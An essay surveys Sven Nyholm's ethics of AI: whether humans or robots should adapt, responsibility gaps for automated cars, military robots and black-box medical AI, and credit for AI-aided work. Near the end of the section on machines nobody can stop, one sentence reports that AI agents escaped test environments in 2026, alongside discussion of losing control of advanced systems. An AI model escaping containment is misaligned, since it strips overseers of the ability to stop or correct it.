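# Sven Nyholm on responsibility for what machines do and the moral status of robots

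## Who Sven Nyholm is and where the argument about humans and robots begins

Sven Nyholm is a philosopher who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence, the branch of applied ethics concerned with how people should build, use and live with machines that do what only people used to do. Two questions recur in Nyholm's work. The first is who is responsible for what a machine does, such as when a driverless car kills a pedestrian or a chatbot writes a good essay. The second is how people should treat machines that look or talk like human beings. Both questions relate to a broader claim in the 2020 book *Humans and Robots* that people and robots are poorly suited to each other, and that one or the other will have to change.

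Nyholm studied philosophy and music, took a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Michigan in 2012, and then spent three years as a researcher in Cologne. He then worked at the technical university in Eindhoven (2015 to 2019) and at Utrecht (2019 to 2023). According to LMU Munich's staff page, *Prof. Dr. Sven Nyholm*, he has been Professor of Ethics of Artificial Intelligence there since 2023 and is also principal investigator for AI ethics at the Munich Center for Machine Learning. His first book, from 2015, is a study of Kant. Martin Sand (2020) observes in the review *Sven Nyholm: Humans and Robots* that Kant's principle of respect for humanity returns in Nyholm's later suggestion that people may owe humanlike robots some respect for humanity's sake.

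### What the books are for

*Humans and Robots* argues for a thesis about how robots should behave around people and how people should behave around robots. Its main cases are self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, sex robots and Sophia, a humanoid robot that Saudi Arabia made an honorary citizen.

*This Is Technology Ethics* (2023) is a textbook that opens with the question of what technology is and short accounts of the main ethical theories, including Confucian and Ubuntu ethics. Later chapters cover the control of technology, responsibility for machines, machines as friends and colleagues, and the idea that humans might merge with their devices. In separate reviews, Miriam Gorr (2023) calls the book accessible, and Tobias Flattery reports using it as the core text of an undergraduate course, where students found it easy to read.

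Flattery also had complaints, mainly about the pages on value alignment, the problem of getting technologies to serve human values. Nyholm spends 13 pages sorting cases by whether a technology is good or bad as a means or in itself, with examples including driverless cars, nuclear missiles and soap dispensers. Flattery thought the distinctions astute but feared they would bore beginners. The general treatment also left little room for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle a very wide range of tasks, which most people now associate with the phrase "alignment problem".

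In a *Book review* for a technology-assessment journal, Michael Schmidt (2024) praised the chapter on method, in which Nyholm treats reflective equilibrium as common ground. This is the practice of adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases against each other until they agree. Schmidt objected that nearly all the topics are digital, with gene editing, for instance, left out, and that Nyholm seems to equate general AI with strong AI. Generality depends on how many tasks a system can do, whereas "strong AI" is the philosopher John Searle's label for a system with real mental capacities, such as consciousness. A system could be general without being strong, and anyone who equates the two will be tempted to infer a machine's moral standing from its skills. By November 2026 Nyholm was distinguishing between them. In the second part of K.B. Miller's interview (2026), *AI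 ethicist Sven Nyholm discusses authorship, consciousness, and governing smart machines*, he treats whether AGI would be conscious as an open question.

Nyholm's newest book, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence: A Philosophical Introduction* (2026), is about AI alone. It covers responsibility, meaning in life, authorship, artificial consciousness and AI imitations of living or dead people. It also discusses control, value alignment and "gambling with the future of humanity", which is roughly the material Flattery had wanted more of. Nyholm, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and John Zerilli also published *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a collection of 29 contributions for classroom and scholarly use. A short book on AI and authorship is in progress.

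### Five terms

*Agency* is the capacity to act. Nyholm uses a functional account, in which an agent pursues goals in response to representations of its surroundings. A self-driving car that detects a cyclist, slows down and continues to its destination has agency in this minimal sense.

A *responsibility gap* occurs when a machine causes an outcome that someone should answer for, but nobody can fairly be held responsible. For example, an autonomous weapon might kill a civilian even though its designers, operator and commanding officer had all done everything that could reasonably be asked of them. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) links the worry about such gaps to a habit among ethicists of attributing independent agency to machines. In his own model, robots collaborate with humans who direct them.

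A being has *moral status* if how we treat it matters morally for that being's own sake. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog, but a parked car has no moral status, so kicking it wrongs at most the owner.

*Anthropomorphism* is the tendency to attribute human minds and traits to things that are not human, as when someone feels sorry for a robot vacuum cleaner stuck under the sofa. Nyholm uses *mind-reading* to mean the ordinary habit of explaining behaviour by supposing thoughts, wishes and feelings behind it, as when a pedestrian sees a driver brake and concludes that the driver has noticed someone at the kerb. The habit works well among people, and nobody could do without it, but it produces anthropomorphism when people apply it to machines.

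### Adapt the robots or adapt the people

The general argument of *Humans and Robots* has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human minds, and the ethical and legal frameworks people live by, developed long before there were robots or AI.
2. They are therefore badly suited, or at least less than ideally suited, to dealing with robots and AI.
3. The mismatch can harm people or put them at risk.
4. So, for their own sake, people must either adapt robots and AI to human nature or try to adapt human minds to robots and AI.

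Diego Morales (2023) explains in *A Review of - Humans and Robots* that the mismatch is both psychological and institutional. On the institutional side, legal definitions usually require an agent to act freely and spontaneously, which robots do not seem able to do. People may therefore err by reading wishes and intentions into a robot, or by leaving it out of legal discussion as though it had done nothing.

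On the psychological side, Nyholm relies on four features of the human mind. One is mind-reading, and another is dual processing, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's division between quick, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Because of dual processing, a visitor can know that Sophia is not a person and still feel that a person has just said hello. The third feature is tribal tendencies, the sorting of others into an in-group and an out-group, which Nyholm takes from the psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene. He calls the last feature laziness, "for lack of a better term", meaning that people save energy and effort wherever they can, which makes them behave quite differently from robots.

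### The example of mixed traffic

Nyholm and a frequent co-author, Jilles Smids, have examined what adaptation would involve on roads that automated cars share with human drivers. In 2015, automated vehicles were involved in just under 20 crashes. In most, a person driving an ordinary car hit the back of a slow-moving automated one. The crashes did little damage, and analysts mostly blamed the humans.

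Part of the trouble was that automated cars and human drivers drove differently. Developers at the time built automated cars to optimise, reaching the destination with as little danger, fuel and delay as possible. These cars accelerated gently, came to a complete halt at every stop sign and stayed a long while behind a cyclist before overtaking. Human drivers satisfice, which means they drive just well enough to get where they are going, and they speed, follow too closely and bend rules. Automated cars and human drivers also had difficulty predicting each other. An automated car had to predict a driver's next move from outward signs such as speed and position, and researchers did not yet know which readings indicated safe behaviour. The driver behind an automated car expected it to roll forward when a person would have, and could not use a wave or a glance to find out whether it would.

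Most commentators wanted to change the cars. An adviser to a Dutch government project proposed "naughty software" that would break traffic rules in situations where many people do. Nyholm and Smids object that much of what such software would copy is wrong. Speeding, for example, exposes others to more risk than citizens have democratically agreed to accept, so it is a poor model for a machine. Where human and automated driving differ, they propose keeping, if possible, whichever style law and morality favour. They also consider leaving some tasks to the person inside the automated car. This would be fair only if an average driver could do those tasks, which rules out a sudden takeover moments before a crash.

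Adapting the drivers instead would mostly mean putting devices in ordinary cars. A speed limiter would keep people within the speed limits that automated cars already followed, and owners could have one fitted to most older cars at reasonable cost. An alcohol interlock, which keeps a car from starting if the driver has been drinking, would bring drivers' alertness closer to the constant level of a machine's. Nyholm returned to the proposal in *Humans and Robots*, where, as Sand reports, he defends making speed regulation mandatory.

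Drivers will object that speed limiters take away their freedom, and a Canadian truck driver took that objection to court. Nyholm and Smids reply that neither law nor morality grants anyone a freedom to speed, so a limiter removes only the physical ability to do something the driver had no right to do. Some legal philosophers, including Jeremy Waldron, think that part of human dignity lies in applying the law to oneself, and a limiter applies the speed limit for the driver. Nyholm and Smids answer that this ideal can hardly extend to every law regardless of the consequences, that drivers would still have plenty of other rules to follow by choice, and that protection of life and limb is also part of a dignified status. They also argue that if automated driving turns out to be much safer, people who keep driving by hand are turning down the safer option and owe others some extra precaution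 in return.

The reply about freedom overlooks emergencies. Even if nobody has a general right to speed, a driver rushing an injured passenger to hospital may be justified in speeding, and a limiter with no override would prevent it. The argument from extra precaution seems stronger, though it depends on its condition being true. City streets complicate matters further because drivers share them with other people. According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023), every strategy proposed so far for such streets has had drawbacks for values like safety, democracy or accountability. A limiter helps a cyclist by slowing the ordinary cars nearby, but it does not help the cyclist predict what an automated car will do.

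### What survives criticism

Christoph Durt (2022), in a review of *Humans and Robots*, finds the conclusion of the general argument very plausible but the premise about history unnecessary. The conclusion follows as long as human minds and frameworks are less than ideal for dealing with robots, the mismatch can do harm, and people should protect themselves from harm, regardless of when the minds and frameworks developed. Nyholm grants that the details of how minds evolved do not matter much to an argument this general.

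The traffic case supports Durt. A driver who runs into a waiting automated car is acting on habits learned over some years among other human drivers, and human evolution adds little to the explanation. Human minds also evolved before bicycles and the alphabet, and most people manage both, so the age of our minds does not by itself prove that they fit badly with newer technology. The premise about history is at most a reason to look for problems.

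Durt also criticizes Nyholm for naming the four features of the mind and then hardly applying them. Mind-reading gets its own chapter, and Durt is persuaded that people are naturally inclined to read minds into robots. But tribalism comes up only once more, in a remark about Sophia, and Nyholm doesn't explain how it distorts people's dealings with robots or what anyone should do about it. The complaint seems fair, although Nyholm had the material for a partial answer. Satisficing drivers are lazy in his sense, and the driver who expects the car ahead to roll forward is reading it as though a person were driving. It is harder to see what tribalism would explain about driving.

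Durt also regretted that the book passed over borderline cases such as chatbots. Nyholm has since discussed them in the first part of Miller's interview (2026), where he describes people who treat a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner and then quickly switch to using it as a tool to produce a student essay that they hand in as their own. He attributes this partly to design, since a chat window works just like texting with another person. He does not mention dual processing there, but this behavior illustrates the idea better than any example from road traffic.

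Sand would cut a different part of the argument, the debatable claims that human minds are unfit. On Sand's view, robots so obviously strain existing ethics and law that most readers would have accepted the conclusion without those claims. But cutting them would remove too much. Outdated law is a reason to change the law or the robots, not people, and Nyholm's argument differs from an ordinary call for better regulation because it suggests that people may sometimes have to adapt.

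The argument survives in a weaker form. Where people and robots fit each other badly enough to cause harm, something has to change, and nobody should assume in advance that it must be the robot. Stated that generally, the argument is close to a truism, since, as Durt remarks, using nearly any technology effectively takes some adjustment to it. The choice between adapting robots and adapting minds is also too narrow. A speed limiter changes the driver's car but not the driver's mind, and Durt adds that adapting to a robot may only mean learning what that particular robot can do. Nyholm and Smids's rule of keeping the better of two behaviours is more specific than the general argument. It is easy to apply to speeding, which few people would defend on principle. It gives less guidance when the legal idea of an agent fits badly, because we must first settle what a robot's behaviour amounts to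 and how much of it to attribute to the people behind the machine.

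## Car crashes and military robots: who answers for the harm

On Valentine's Day 2016, one of Google's self-driving cars drove into a bus in Mountain View, California. The crash damaged the car but injured nobody. Earlier collisions had always been blamed on human drivers, but Google admitted some responsibility for this one in its accident report and promised to make the software better at predicting what buses and other large vehicles would do. In May, a Tesla Model S on "autopilot" hit a truck that its sensors had missed, instantly killing the man in the Tesla. Tesla expressed sympathy for the family but insisted that the customer is "always in control and responsible". It also promised to make its sensors cope better with strong sunlight.

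Nyholm opens *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* with these two crashes. Google and Tesla disagreed about who should answer for a crash, but both thought somebody should. Several philosophers writing at the time were less sure that someone would always be responsible.

### Why there might be nobody to blame

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft identifies its target correctly and bombs it for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when the aircraft has no pilot.

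The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people. More importantly, a weapon that learns from experience may come to make decisions that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He thinks it would be unfair to punish the commanding officer for the machine's choice, though the officer looks like a better candidate than the programmers. An officer who orders artillery fire answers for the shells that land off target, but if the weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it. As for the weapon itself, Sparrow holds that responsibility requires the possibility of punishment and punishment requires suffering, and he doubts that a machine could ever suffer in a way that would move us as a person's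 suffering does. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths in it. In *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (2017), John Danaher calls Sparrow's argument the classic statement of the problem.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) reach a milder conclusion about cars in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*. They assume that automated cars will be safer than the average driver. Because heavy liability could stop manufacturers from developing cars that would save lives, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would limit it, except when a company knowingly sells a car with a major safety defect. The person in the car could have a duty to watch the road and intervene, but only while people have a real chance of doing so. German cars averaged about one injury accident every 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and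 2009. If automated cars do better than that, few people will be able to stay alert for such a rare emergency while sitting idle. On this view, publicly blaming them for a death they could not have prevented would be a form of defamation.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also reject putting the whole burden on the person whose car happens to crash, because that person took the same risk as every other user and had worse luck. They propose that all users share the cost through a tax or mandatory insurance, perhaps based partly on how far each car drives.

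An insurance payment compensates a victim's family without giving them anyone to blame. Danaher calls what is left over the retribution gap. He draws on psychological evidence that people are retributivists by nature, so when a robot does harm they will want someone punished even if nobody is a fitting target. Oimann and Tollon write in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that this desire could remain unsatisfied even if philosophers closed the responsibility gap. They also report Steven Kraaijeveld's reply that our retributive intuitions are a poor guide to who deserves blame. That is a good reason not to punish an engineer just because people are angry, though it won't reduce their anger.

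### What kind of agent is a car?

Nyholm first replies that unpredictability alone doesn't excuse anyone. Suppose someone owns equipment that runs on a randomizing algorithm, and knows that it is dangerous and that nobody can predict or control what it will do. If the owner uses it anyway and it hurts someone, the owner is responsible.

Sparrow could accept all of this. He too says that randomness is not autonomy, and his artillery officer answers for stray shells. He thinks the obstacle to blaming the officer is the machine's own choice. Nyholm agrees that unpredictability could open a responsibility gap only if it came from some substantial kind of agency in the machine, so the dispute is about what kind of agency robots have. Many writers had assumed that robots have a great deal of agency. Mark Coeckelbergh, for example, had written that the user of an automated car transfers all agency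 to the machine.

Nyholm sorts agents by what they can do. His simplest example comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who imagines a robot that roams a room looking for objects of a certain shape and puts any it finds in a bucket. People playing a sport do something more advanced, because they pursue their goals within rules, often under a referee who can step in. Responsible agents can also discuss whether they acted rightly, and may defend their actions against a critic by appealing to principles they think others could accept.

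| Kind of agency | What the agent can do | Automated car | Small child | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Pursue a goal in response to representations of its surroundings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Principled | Pursue a goal within rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised and deferential | Follow rules under an authority who can stop it or take over | Yes | Yes | Yes, but can also act unsupervised |
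| Responsible | Understand criticism, and defend or change its actions in reply | No | Not yet | Yes |

An automated car has more than basic agency, because it also follows the traffic rules its programmers gave it. The person inside, or the engineers who monitor and update the car, can always overrule it. But nobody can argue with the car about whether it should have overtaken a cyclist. A small child is in much the same position, though a child can do far more kinds of things than the car can.

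Nyholm's argument about responsibility does not depend on whether the car is conscious. In Miller's interview, Nyholm recalls Elon Musk calling self-driving cars "semi-conscious robots on wheels" and supposes Musk meant that they sense their surroundings and respond sensibly in traffic. Those abilities are roughly what Nyholm means by basic agency. Whether they are also enough for any degree of consciousness is a separate question.

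### Who set the goal

Supervision alone does not make an action a collaboration. A child who plays with toys while a parent watches is acting alone, because playing was the child's own idea. But if the parent tells the child to rake the leaves and watches to see that the job goes as the parent wants, Nyholm regards them as gardening together, even though the child does most of the work.

Automated cars resemble the child with the rake. The traveller decides to go to the grocery store, while designers and lawmakers decide how safely the car must drive and which rules it must obey. Military robots likewise serve goals that their commanders set. In a 2012 report that Nyholm cites, the US military's Defense Science Board told commanders that humans supervise every machine to some degree and that the best results come from humans and machines working together.

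To connect this with responsibility, Nyholm imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank on the adult's initiative. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would give orders if necessary. The adult is responsible, having initiated and managed the robbery, and is the only fully responsible agent of the two.

He then applies the same reasoning to robots. In a case modelled on the Tesla crash, the person riding in a car on autopilot is responsible, because they supervise the driving and would take over if needed. In a case modelled on the Google crash, the makers monitor the car and keep updating it until it drives as they think it should, so they are mainly responsible. An officer who sets a military robot's goals, and will stop using it if it fails to achieve them, is in the same position as the person supervising the car. Sometimes the robot's designers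 also track whether the officers are satisfied and adjust the robot to suit them. Nyholm has no doubt that the officers and designers are then responsible, but how to divide the responsibility between them is a real question. His example of a genuine responsibility gap is a robot that materializes out of nowhere on a battlefield and joins the fighting.

Schulzke answers Sparrow similarly in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, arguing that the military chain of command can be used to determine who is responsible.

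Sparrow, however, had used armed children to support the opposite conclusion. Child soldiers are too young to answer for what they do, yet too independent for the adults who send them into battle to control them. When they kill civilians, he writes, nobody is responsible for the deaths, and he expects robots to be in the same position. The bank robber has more control than many commanders, since the robber is there to intervene. Even so, Sparrow's conclusion is hard to accept, because a commander who arms a child and sends it into a village has knowingly created a danger and has a great deal to answer for, whatever the child then does. Oimann and Tollon describe Johannes Himmelreich's similar argument that a commander using autonomous weapons may have no control over a particular harm but still control the risk of it. The commander may not deserve the same punishment as someone who ordered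 the killing, so Sparrow's worry about fairness partly stands.

### Finding the responsible humans

Nyholm offers no formula for dividing responsibility among the humans. He proposes asking the following about a car in automated mode, and much the same about a military robot:

- Who is supervising and controlling it?
- Who can start it, take over from it or at least stop it?
- Whose preferences about driving style does it follow?
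- Who is better placed to observe how it behaves on the road?
- Who understands how it works, at least in broad terms?

He would also ask who owns the car and what role each person has, since people can be responsible for things they do not directly control.

These questions do not clearly vindicate Tesla. The driver may have been able to take over, but Tesla built the system that was steering, and its promise to improve the sensors makes the case rather like Google's. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's doubt about human attention also applies. Nyholm stipulates that the driver is watching and ready, but a real driver who has sat idle for an hour may not be able to supervise the car in practice, and then the first two questions point towards the company instead. Tesla's statement holds up only if the driver had a realistic chance of seeing the truck and braking in time.

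The question about understanding has become harder for some newer systems. Nyholm told Miller in November 2026 that we don't know exactly how to interpret and understand AI systems, which is one reason they are hard to govern. A driver may only need to know that the car detects things poorly in strong sunlight. Opaque medical AI is a harder case, and Nyholm has since argued that it does create responsibility gaps.

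### Several people who are not a team

Critics have pointed out that the answers to Nyholm's questions may be different people. One person might be able to stop a car, another to update it and a third to monitor it, while it drives in a style that suits a fourth. Nyholm himself describes a simpler case, in which the owner sends the car to the grocery store and the manufacturer determines how it gets there. Both collaborate with the car but hardly with each other, and they have different interests and share no chain of command. Nyholm leaves open how to divide the blame between them if the car crashes on the way. The critics conclude that a responsibility gap can remain even after everyone involved has been identified, especially if several unconnected groups wrote the software.

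The law could hold the manufacturer responsible for every crash. Everybody would know in advance who was responsible, but many people would think it unfair to punish a company for a crash that nobody there could have foreseen. Dividing the blame among everyone involved is fairer to each of them, but the small shares may not add up to anything that seems proportionate to a death. This is Danaher's problem again, and Nyholm's questions do little to solve it, because knowing who was responsible for which part of a crash may not satisfy anyone who wants punishment.

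The objection is weaker as an argument for responsibility gaps. After a building collapses, it can take years to work out which of the architects, builders and inspectors was responsible for what, but people don't conclude from the delay that none of them was responsible. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the single concept of a responsibility gap with two, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". A distinction like this between problems of knowledge and problems of control would help here, since the case of the car owner and the manufacturer is at least partly a problem of knowledge.

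The case is harder when everybody took reasonable care. Each person's share of the blame is then zero, so the total is zero however the shares are added up. *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023) argues that there is still no responsibility gap, because some harms are blameless, and where blame is appropriate it falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers, regulators and others. On this view, the concern should be a "control gap", which exists when a machine poses more risk than is morally acceptable.

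### Partners or instruments

Other critics deny that people and robots collaborate at all. Philosophers who study joint action generally agree that doing something together takes a shared intention, which two strangers walking side by side down a street lack, but they disagree about what a shared intention is. Margaret Gilbert thinks it involves commitments that oblige each party to the other, which rules out any agent that cannot have obligations, including cars.

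Michael Bratman's account is less demanding. Suppose Anna and Ben intend to walk home together. According to Bratman, each intends that they walk home, and that they do so because of both their intentions and through plans that fit together. All of this is common knowledge between them. An automated car can do its job without meeting these conditions. It pursues a destination while the passenger uses it to get home, and neither has to intend that *the two of them* drive there. Nyholm has in mind a hierarchy with the human in charge, but that does not remove the difficulty. Even if Anna is Ben's boss and he adjusts his plans to her orders, they still need a shared intention to act together.

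The alternative is that people use robots as instruments, and that some of these instruments are agents, as police dogs are. A police dog's trainer has to make sure that the dog is fit for the work and that its handler can control it and knows the risks. The handler has to keep it from attacking bystanders. If it bites one anyway, we ask whether the trainer or the handler neglected something. Makers and users of robots would have similar but stricter duties, since they have more control over a robot than anyone has over a dog. The bank robbery fits this account just as well, because an obvious complaint against the adult is that he or she *used* a child to rob a bank. An investigator could also put nearly all of Nyholm's questions to the people responsible for a police dog.

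Nyholm could reply that he uses "collaboration" functionally, as he does "agency", so that a robot collaborates whenever it pursues someone else's goal under that person's supervision. But then the word adds nothing to what he has already said about goals and supervision, and theories of how people share responsibility for what they do together would apply to robots only by analogy.

The objection seems right to me as a point about joint action, but it leaves most of Nyholm's conclusion standing.

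A machine's agency does not by itself free the people who built, sold or deployed it from responsibility for the harm it does, and the questions for identifying those people remain useful. But Nyholm would have to give up the claim that theories of collaborative agency explain why they are responsible. He would also have to soften his statement that there should be no question whether the humans involved bear significant responsibility. An ordinary instrument sometimes hurts someone even though its maker and user did everything right, and people call that an accident. Nyholm's statement could still be true of such cases if "responsibility" meant only having to explain what happened, pay for it and put it right.

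### When nobody can stop the machine

Nyholm's model covers robots that people can control, at least indirectly, and can update or switch off. He grants that people might lose control of an advanced robot, that it would then no longer make sense to call it a collaborator, and that genuine responsibility gaps could follow. He advises building only cars and weapons that people can control, though he allows that more independence might suit a robot companion. He also recommends developing a separate account of responsibility for machines that get out of control.

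Sparrow gives reasons to doubt that armies will follow this advice. As combat speeds up, a person may not have enough time to make a decision. The communications link to a human supervisor is an obvious target for the enemy. Once one country has weapons that work without supervision, the others will have a strong incentive to get them. Outside the military, AI companies disclosed in 2026 that some of their agents had got out of test environments. Nyholm's 2017 paper was not about such systems, but its question about who can stop the machine applies to them.

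However, losing control of a machine does not necessarily excuse anyone. The reasoning in Nyholm's own randomizing example implies that people who release a machine knowing they may be unable to stop it are responsible for taking that risk. There would be a responsibility gap only if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the loss of control, or perhaps if the harm were so great that no one's blame could be proportionate to it.

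Nyholm has since described the development of AI as a gamble of this kind. In The Creative Process' *The Ethics of AI w/ Sven Nyholm*, a podcast interview from around the end of 2025, he describes what he calls "the AI wager": we are betting on AI to solve many of our problems and make everything better, while gambling, at the extreme, with the future of humanity. Anyone who knowingly makes such a bet can hardly claim afterwards that the loss was unforeseeable. But Nyholm's "we" includes many people who never agreed to the bet and cannot call it off. His question about who is able to stop the machine would lead first to the companies and governments that can.

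## Medical AI and chatbot-written texts: blame and credit when the machine does the work

A radiologist studies a patient's X-ray and suspects that a tumour is malignant. A diagnostic AI system with a better record than his own classifies the tumour as benign with high confidence. The radiologist has disagreed with the system several times before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, treatment starts too late, and the patient dies. Without the system, he would have stuck to his own diagnosis.

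Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, use this invented case to argue in four steps:

1. "Black box" healthcare AI creates responsibility gaps.
2. If nobody deals with these gaps, they cause serious moral problems.
3. The people involved should deal with them through shared responsibilization, which means voluntarily taking on responsibility for an outcome for which they are not, strictly speaking, to blame.
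4. If they do, doctors may permissibly use such systems.

A black box is a system whose inner workings nobody, including its programmers, can interpret. One example is a Google system for reading mammograms that was in the news in 2020. Its developers gave it 91,000 images with known diagnoses, and it adjusted its internal values until its answers matched. They could compare its errors with radiologists' errors but could not find out why it labelled a particular image cancerous. The system did better than American radiologists on average, but it sometimes missed a cancer that all six radiologists in a comparison had found.

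### Why the radiologist is not simply to blame

Lang and colleagues adopt the view that people are morally responsible for something only if they knew enough about it and had enough control over it. Ignorance is an excuse unless it is the person's own fault. The radiologist knew that the system was sometimes wrong, but neither he nor the programmers could have known that it was wrong about this patient.

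Some philosophers deny that this leaves a gap. One group appeals to accepted standards. A factory may be allowed to deliver batches in which 2.5% of the goods are defective, and perhaps a system that diagnoses cancer correctly 97.5% of the time likewise does all that anyone can demand of it. Alex London adds that medicine was opaque long before AI. Doctors often cannot explain the overall impression behind a diagnosis, and they prescribe some drugs without knowing how those drugs work.

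Lang and colleagues reply that this assumes existing medical standards are morally good enough. That reply is too hasty. If the system is more accurate and the radiologist had no way to resolve the disagreement, he did nothing wrong, as Lang and colleagues accept. A better reply would be that a doctor who did nothing wrong may still owe the family something.

The other group traces responsibility back to whoever delegated the task. In Ezio Di Nucci's example, hospital staff who use a machine to run a lottery for scarce resources are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a board. Lang and colleagues point out that the hospital has already decided to hold a lottery and uses the machine only to carry it out. The radiologist consults the system to decide what to do, so his position is much less like the dart thrower's.

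### What someone owes the patient

The second step relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can", which means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Doctors ordinarily have duties to prevent errors, explain their diagnoses, answer for harm and keep it from happening again, and they can, at least in principle, fulfil all of these. A black box makes this doubtful, and patients lose something they had a right to expect. For example, if informed consent includes an explanation on request, a diagnosis that nobody can explain may violate it.

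Lang and colleagues distinguish four gaps and divide them between the hospital and the developers:

| Gap | What the duty involves | Who takes it on |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory | Foreseeing where the system will fail and preventing harm | Programmers and their company |
| Explanatory | Explaining how the system reached its diagnosis | Doctors and hospital |
| Retrospective accountability | Answering for the harm, for example by apology or compensation | Doctors and hospital |
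| Corrective | Preventing the same error in future | Programmers and their company |

In the radiologist's case, he would tell the patient that he had relied on a technology that rarely makes mistakes, that his failure to recommend a biopsy had caused grave harm, and that he was sorry. The hospital might help with the family's medical and financial losses, even if it did not regard the error as malpractice. The company would study the error and use it to recalibrate the system. Lang and colleagues think the company would owe this partly to the victim. When a 12-year-old boy died of sepsis after a New York hospital wrongly discharged him in 2012, the hospital introduced new discharge checklists to protect later patients, but also to make some amends to the boy and his family.

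The division follows the work that each party already does, and no single person has to take on all the responsibility. But someone can accept a duty and still be unable to fulfil it. If nobody can find out why the system classified the tumour as benign, a doctor who volunteers to explain it cannot do so. The doctor can, however, tell the patient beforehand that the diagnosis rests on a system nobody can see into, how often it errs and that the doctor's own opinion was different. The company can retrain the system without knowing what went wrong. These substitutes are useful, and the patient in the example would have benefited greatly from the doctor's warning, but they only narrow the explanatory and corrective gaps.

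### Taking responsibility at will

Lang and colleagues borrow Maximilian Kiener's idea that people can take on unassigned responsibility through a speech act, much as saying "I promise" creates an obligation. "It was my fault" can be an honest confession, but people also say it to settle a dispute when nobody can establish who was at fault.

The comparison with promises is convincing for some kinds of responsibility. A doctor can take on an obligation to answer the family's questions, stay in touch with them and help them get compensation. But nobody becomes blameworthy just by accepting blame, because blame requires an actual fault. A family that wants someone punished will therefore still face what Danaher calls the retribution gap. In the apology that Lang and colleagues suggest, the radiologist says he is sorry to have *failed* in his responsibility for the patient's health, which is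 misleading if he did nothing wrong. He could say instead that he decided to trust the system, that the decision turned out terribly, and that he will answer for it.

If nobody volunteers, Lang and colleagues classify the case as what the philosopher Shlomo Cohen calls "forced supererogation". A supererogatory act goes beyond duty, and a person who declines to perform one has usually done nothing wrong. In Cohen's cases, taking on the burden is especially praiseworthy and refusing is wrong, yet the person who refuses is not to blame.

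They think refusing is wrong because the hospital and the developers chose the black box knowing that it would make errors nobody could explain. Without the system, the hospital would still face human bias and error, so it would be ignorant of something either way. On their view, those who choose must accept the consequences. They also say that doctors will be *culpably* ignorant whichever option they take, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that nobody is to blame. They describe the gaps as "collectively and informedly consented to", but they mean by those who make, buy and use the system, and nothing in the example suggests that anyone asked the patient.

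If refusing is blameless, a hospital that stays silent on its lawyers' advice does wrong, but the family cannot blame anyone for it, which leaves much the same gap as before. Lang and colleagues answer the worry about lawsuits by pointing out that a more accurate system should reduce liability overall. That may reassure a hospital with thousands of patients, but it is less help to an individual doctor deciding whether to apologize.

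Settling these duties in advance would be safer. A hospital could refuse to buy a system unless the company agreed to investigate errors, and it could include explanation and compensation in its own terms of treatment. Doctors and companies would still take on the duties voluntarily, by accepting a job or signing a contract, but they could not drop them after a death. The fourth step would then be more plausible, though the justification for using the system would still depend mainly on its accuracy. Apologizing for errors would not make it permissible to use a system that was worse than the doctors it overruled.

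### Did Nyholm change his mind?

In 2017 Nyholm saw little room for responsibility gaps as long as people directed a machine and could stop it. The radiologist had that kind of control, since he chose to consult the system and could have ignored its answer, but he couldn't tell whether the answer was right. To that extent the 2023 argument concerns a different problem, lack of understanding, which Nyholm had treated lightly in his earlier account. There he asked only who understood the machine "in broad terms", as the radiologist may well have done.

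The two papers conflict more directly over collaboration. In Nyholm's bank robbery example, only the adult is fully responsible. Lang and colleagues agree that collaboration offers the best chance of showing that the radiologist is responsible. But they find it strange to conclude that he bears *all* the responsibility, since working with someone else is normally a reason for less than full blame. The radiologist gets the rest of the blame only because the AI cannot be to blame for anything.

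Nyholm can consistently hold that humans bear significant responsibility and that some responsibility is still missing. But he does seem to have changed his mind about how common responsibility gaps are. In 2017, his example of a genuine gap was a robot that appears out of nowhere. By 2023, he thought ordinary hospital software could create one. This evidence is slightly weaker because the later paper has three authors. Lang wrote the first draft, and Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby added to it and edited it. All three agreed on the contents, so Nyholm is committed to the conclusion, but he may not have come up with every argument.

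### When the machine gets it right

Suppose instead that the tumour had been benign. The patient would have avoided an unnecessary biopsy, and the radiologist would have deserved some praise for knowing when to defer. He could hardly take credit for the diagnosis, since his own was wrong. The programmers would deserve credit for building a good system, but they could not explain how it got this case right. In 2021, Danaher and Nyholm wrote about an "achievement gap", a gap in credit for good outcomes that parallels the gap in blame for bad ones.

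An apparent gap in credit may only mean that nobody has worked out who contributed what. Svensson (2026) mentions a dispute over the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in the opinion piece *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* ("Should philosophers use more AI?"). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with the help of ChatGPT when OpenAI published a solution. Buckmaster says that OpenAI's model had stored his unfinished work, so the company's team could have seen it. Whether they did is a question of fact, and the answer would affect who deserves credit.

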